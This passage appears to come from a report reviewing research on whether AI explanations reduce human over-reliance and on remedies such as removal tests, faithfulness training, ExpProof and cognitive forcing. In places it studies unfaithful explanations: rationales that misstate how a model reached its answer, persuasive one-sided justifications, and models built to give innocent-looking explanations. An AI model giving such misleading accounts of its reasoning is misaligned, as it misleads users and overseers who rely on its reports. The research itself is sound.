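The strongest evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from a task where people could check them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made little difference when the mazes were easy, but when the mazes were hard, an explanation that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced over-reliance.

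Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice about effort. Checking an answer takes time, and people are more willing to do it if the explanation saves them a lot of work or if they have more to gain from being right. A person can check whether a wall blocks a highlighted route through a maze much faster than they can find a route. Checking an argument about an unfamiliar physics problem may take as much knowledge as solving the problem.

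Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In search of verifiability* that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. This fits Kim's results, since a source gives people something to check the answer against. It also fits Bansal's results on book reviews, where people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. It fits the JAMA trial less well, since most of the harm remained even though the clinicians had the training to recognize that bone density was irrelevant.

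Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that Vasconcelos's mazes are not typical. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than without any AI, but no better than with an AI that gave only its answer. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

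Explanations can change people's decisions even when their average effect is near zero. In the beer reviews, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but had almost no overall effect. Averages over many tasks also combine explanations that people can check with ones they can't. Many of the experiments used highlighted words or numerical scores, which may persuade people less than a fluent paragraph from a language model.

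### Whether faithfulness makes a difference

Most of these experiments vary whether people see an explanation, not whether it is faithful. In many of them, none of the explanations could have been faithful. Kim and colleagues fixed Theta's answers in advance and then asked ChatGPT why each one was correct. Danry and colleagues did much the same with GPT-3, so even their honest explanations don't describe how an AI reached a verdict. The AI in the maze experiments was simulated. The experiments show how reading reasons affects people, and the results would be the same if the reasons had nothing to do with how a real model works.

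Two experiments, on the beer and book reviews, allow a rough comparison between partly faithful explanations and unfaithful ones. Bansal and colleagues showed some participants words that LIME had identified as influencing the model. LIME only approximates a model, so these explanations were only partly faithful. Other participants saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked because they were convincing, without regard to what the model had used. When both kinds of explanation had the same layout, accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.19 for beer and 0.43 for books).

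Participants liked the researcher's phrases, however. For the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the phrases said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only the AI's confidence.

In Palod's experiment, R1's chain of thought is the closest thing to a record of how the model reached its answer, though it may omit important causes. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanation from the problem and the answer alone. People who read the chain of thought separated right from wrong answers by 21 points, compared with 16 for people who read the one-sided explanation, a difference well within the range of chance. The two texts also differed greatly in length and style, so even a clear difference wouldn't have isolated the effect of faithfulness.

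Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the model reached its answer:

| Explanation | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI got its answer |
|---|---|
| One-sided explanation by a second model | 83.0% |
| Arguments on both sides by a second model | 72.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.0% |
| Full chain of thought | 56.5% |

Readers gave the highest ratings to the two texts whose author had no access to R1's reasoning. A clear argument for an answer is easier to follow than pages of calculation and backtracking, and readers apparently mistook that clarity for insight into the model.

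Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people before their main experiment, and 9 of them likewise treated ChatGPT's responses as at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some did so because the responses were laid out step by step, and others because they included sources. Four people who knew a lot about language models disagreed, and one of them said that ChatGPT describes how a normal person would reach the answer.

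Based on Palod's figures, a company that tested explanations by asking users which one best showed how the AI had reached its answer would therefore have chosen the one-sided argument. That argument was written by a model that had no information about how the answer was reached, and it was the only explanation that led people to accept more wrong answers than they did without one.

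## Experiments on remedies

A company can change how its product makes explanations, what the product tells users about them, or how people work with the AI's answer. Only the first change can make the explanations more accurate. The second could be a label warning that a link may not be the source of an answer, and the third could be a pause before the answer appears, which can make people more careful.

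### Recording what reached the model

The simplest remedy is a log of what the model received for each output, including documents, customer data and the developer's instructions. If something never reached the model, the product shouldn't give it as a reason. A log would have ruled out two of the reasons on Ms Hale's screen, because her insurer's scoring model received neither the policy nor any information about receipts. The model did receive the claim amount, so ruling out "Unusual claim amount" would take a test rather than a log.

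### Testing a reason before showing it

Suppose an assistant answers 200 questions and cites one passage for each. Before displaying the citations, the company removes each cited passage and has the model answer again. The facts change in 130 answers. The company also reruns all 200 questions with nothing removed, and 20 answers change by chance.

answers credited to the cited passage = 130 − 20 = 110 of 200, or 55%

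The company can't honestly label the other 90 answers "based on this source". Some may have come from the passage anyway, as in the Berlin example, but the test provides no evidence that they did.

The company can't tell from the total which answers make up the 110, because some of the 130 that changed did so by chance. To label individual answers, the company could run each question several times with the passage and several times without it, and keep the label only where the two sets of answers clearly differ. With five runs of each kind, 200 questions would take 2,000 runs.

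Cutting any text from a prompt can also change an answer, and rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal this effect. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) controls for it by deleting other text of the same length as a placebo. Deleting the correct answer from the text given to a model lowered its score for matching that answer by 37 to 65 points out of 100, while deleting the placebo lowered it by at most 13. If removing an irrelevant passage had changed 50 of the 200 answers in the example, the company could have attributed only 80 changes to the cited passages.

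Removal tests take more model runs as the number of documents grows. Removing ten documents one at a time takes 11 runs including the original, by the formula in *Jevidence* (2026). Testing every combination of ten would take 1,024. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, ContextCite, which removes random sets of sources and estimates each one's contribution from the results. Another method predicts the effect of a removal from the model's attention, the numbers that control how strongly it draws on each part of the text. Once trained, this method needs no extra runs, but the product would then display a guess about the result of a removal test.

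Removing one passage also reveals little if another repeats the same fact. The company would have to remove every copy, and software may not find them reliably. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), only 38.6% of the text blocks that keyword matching picked out contained a copy. An additional check raised this to 76.1%.

Abbas and colleagues tested whether removing passages could show if an answer came from a model's memory or from the passages. Given one answer of each kind, guessing would identify the one from memory half the time. Measuring how much less likely the answer became when they removed a passage identified it 54% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. ContextCite did no better than chance on the one model they tried it with. A more precise method, which compared the model's certainty about the disputed number with and without the passages, succeeded 70% to 88% of the time.

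Even that wasn't accurate enough for a product to flag suspect citations. At best, 45% of the flags were right, and the rest cast doubt on sound citations. Flagging may still be worthwhile if missing a false citation is worse than questioning a sound one. When Abbas and colleagues counted a miss as three times as bad, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for the largest model but not at all for three of the six models.

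These results are a weaker objection to the 200-answer test than they seem. Abbas and colleagues altered a fact in a passage and classified answers by whether the model followed the altered version. Removing a passage tests whether the answer depends on having it. The two tests can disagree without either being wrong, because a model can take a fact from a passage that it could also have given from memory. "The answer changes without this source" would therefore be a more accurate label for the result of a removal test than "based on this source".

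### Training models to name what mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) built a similar test into a model's training. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" becomes "Jordan secretly stayed late", and the model's answer changes from saying that Jordan wanted to help to saying that Jordan wanted the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention "secretly".

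The training rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion when it had changed the answer and for leaving it out when it hadn't, so mentioning every insertion wouldn't earn the full reward. Mehta's approach of telling models to report hints may have led them to report hints that weren't there, a risk this training avoids.

Cheah and colleagues scored the explanations by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion. Training raised the score from near zero to as much as 0.664 in two models with eight billion weights, and to 0.691 on a set of questions that the training hadn't included. If insertions changed half of the answers and the explanations mentioned half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.664 would mean that the explanation was still wrong about the insertion 17% of the time.

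The researchers also trained models only to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about as well, but they still didn't mention the influential insertions when asked to explain their answers.

The training transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama3.1-8B became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on opinions didn't help either model disclose the influence of random words. This limits the method's value for products, because developers can't train a model on every influence in advance. For example, a model that has learned to mention inserted words may still fail to mention that a customer's postcode affected its answer.

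Developers also can't collect faithful explanations for a model to imitate, because nobody has a supply of them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model on substitutes. The researchers identified a word that influenced the model's classification and used a template to write it into an explanation. They call these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because they are more likely than the model's own to pass a test of faithfulness, but may still be unfaithful.

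*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) aims to train models to describe both what happens inside them and what changes their answers. Its main hypothesis is that a model can do this better than an explainer built from another model, because it has access to its own internals. If so, that would be another reason to have the answering model explain itself.

### Proving how the company calculated an explanation

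A customer normally has to trust that the company tested an explanation or calculated it correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to check the calculation without seeing the company's model.

A bank that used ExpProof would first publish a code that reveals nothing about its model but prevents the bank from switching to another model later. For each applicant, the bank would then run the model, calculate a LIME explanation, and send both results with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it. LIME runs the model on invented cases, and the applicant's computer would contribute a random number to help choose them, so the bank couldn't pick convenient ones.

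ExpProof requires the bank to use the same model for every applicant and every explanation. This blocks the trick in Le Merrer and Trédan's proof, where the service makes a decision with one classifier but explains a different one that it invented for that person.

Producing a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. Proofs for another version of LIME, which starts from a similar case with the opposite decision, took nearly five minutes each. But the models were tiny, and the neural networks had two layers of 16 units and used at most 23 facts about each applicant. LIME needed the model's output for 300 invented cases, and the proof had to cover all of them, so a language model would require far more computation.

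The proof shows that the bank ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME identified the real cause. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a bank could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and ExpProof would confirm that these came from that model. The proof also doesn't cover a paragraph that a second model writes from LIME's numbers.

### Admitting that a link came afterwards

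A company that can't make its explanations more accurate can still avoid overstating their reliability. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* included the warning, mentioned earlier, that Gemini hadn't necessarily used the linked pages. It also explained that the app highlighted a statement in green if a search had found similar content, and in orange if the search had found different content or nothing relevant. Users therefore couldn't tell from an orange highlight whether a source contradicted the statement.

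Microsoft's design-guide entry *Google Gemini* praises this display for making answers easier to verify. It notes that an explanation of the colours appeared when users clicked "Understand the results". Users who relied on the highlights without opening the help page may never have seen the warning about the links.

The research institute Ai2 describes its tool OLMoTrace more carefully. The tool finds phrases from a model's answer in the model's training data and links to the documents. Ai2 says it shows where a model "may" have learned a sequence of words, and its researchers told GeekWire that a match doesn't prove that the document caused the output. Ai2 uses "may" because even an exact match leaves the cause uncertain, whereas TikTok uses it to cover a fact it could look up.

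None of the experiments covered here tested a label such as "We found these pages after writing the answer". Researchers could show the same answers and links with and without that label, then compare how often people accept right and wrong answers and where they think the answers came from. Even if the label had no effect on people's decisions, it would still be true, which is a reason to use it instead of "Sources".

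### Warning people about errors

A more general warning did badly in an experiment with film recommendations. In *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (2023), Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues showed 164 people templated reasons, such as that a film shared an actor with one they had enjoyed. Some of the reasons contained mistakes, and the researchers warned roughly half of the participants that this could happen.

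| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an error in an accurate reason | 10.7% | 22.0% |
| Reported an error in an inaccurate reason | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Trust in accurate reasons (1 to 3) | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Trust in inaccurate reasons (1 to 3) | 1.51 | 1.39 |

People who got the warning reported errors more often in accurate reasons than in inaccurate ones, and their trust in the accurate reasons fell further. There is no obvious reason a warning would make people worse at catching mistakes, and Balloccu and colleagues don't report whether the differences are statistically significant. Still, the results don't support the idea that a general warning helps people find false reasons.

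People could also, in principle, recognize the mistakes, such as crediting an actor with a film they weren't in. It would be much harder to notice that an accurate fact given as a reason had no effect on the recommendation, and a warning wouldn't supply the information needed to notice it.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, their term for designs that make people stop and think. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, and it correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

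Some participants saw its suggestion and reasons immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results below, from 199 people, cover the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
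| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the choice of new ingredient, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Committing to an answer first worked no better than waiting or clicking a button.

People without AI did far better than both other groups on the questions the AI got wrong, so forcing people to think undid only part of the harm from wrong suggestions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people using these designs also rejected some good suggestions. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by customer satisfaction might pick one that encourages over-reliance.

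Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured what happens to good advice too. Their 400 participants answered law school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Everyone answered first, then read advice from GPT-4o with an explanation and could change their answer. The researchers altered the advice in one of three ways or left it as it was. The table covers the law school questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

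| Advice | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer telling people to verify it | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three changes made people accept wrong advice less often. Highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make them accept correct advice less often, though those drops weren't statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice (p = 0.04). With so many comparisons, one result that close to the 0.05 threshold could easily be due to chance.

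When people estimated the contents of a jar, none of the changes improved appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Leaving out the final calculation reduced the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. It nearly doubled the ratio of the time people spent on the advice to the time they had spent on their first answer. Bo and colleagues conclude that such designs reduce over-reliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance.

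The disclaimer was the least demanding of the three remedies and took people hardly any extra time. But each participant read only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that appears under every answer.

Showing arguments on both sides is another way to make people think. In Palod's experiment, people who saw such arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, though the differences could be due to chance. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld describe a version in which the AI presents evidence for and against several options and recommends none of them. They warn that such designs take more time and effort.

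### Giving people something to check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only as far as people can use them to check the AI's answer, based on a table of 29 experimental tasks. In five tasks, the explanation let people check the answer, for example by showing a route through a maze, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did better together in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they did just as well when people saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation.

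The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. A stricter test would have people classify the explanations without seeing the results. Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree, which makes the theory harder to refute because an explanation that fails to help may not have made checking easy enough.

Fok and Weld's maze examples suggest how to design a better test. If an AI has to say which of three exits is closest, showing the route to its chosen exit doesn't help much, because the person still has to find the routes to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, because people could then compare them.

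They consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A mathematician might find a result by intuition and then write a proof. The proof doesn't describe how the mathematician found the result, but readers can still use it to check the result. Sources added afterwards worked in a similar way in Kim's experiment.

Many decisions don't allow this sort of check. Nobody can verify today that a borrower will default next year, even with a list of the factors a model used. People who reject an answer because its explanation is poor may be rejecting a correct answer, and they still have to solve the problem themselves.

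### Showing no explanation

A company could leave out a reason that may be false and that users can't check. Showing the answer and the AI's confidence worked as well as showing a full explanation in Bansal's experiments. In Eiband's experiments, even empty reasons seemed to raise users' trust. Removing the explanation would also spare people the effort of acting on a false cause. A bookshop that doesn't know why its model ranked a novel first loses little by recommending it without a reason.

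However, leaving out the explanation doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In Palod's experiment, the share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest among people who saw no explanation, although that difference was small too.

Users also lose information they may need beyond the current decision. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations are useful mainly because they help people learn how a model will behave in similar cases. An applicant needs that information to know whether paying off a debt would change a bank's decision.

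People may also need grounds for contesting a decision. Yadav and colleagues point out that a refused loan applicant could use an explanation to prove discrimination in court, which gives the bank a motive to offer one that nobody can contest. US law still requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people deciding whether to accept an AI's recommendation, and acknowledge that explanations can help with audits and legal compliance.

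Only a true reason gives someone grounds for a challenge. If Ms Hale's insurer removed all three reasons from her screen, she wouldn't waste an evening looking for receipts, but she still wouldn't know that her postcode affected the decision. Her right to contest the decision is a reason to tell her about the postcode, not to keep the paragraph about receipts.
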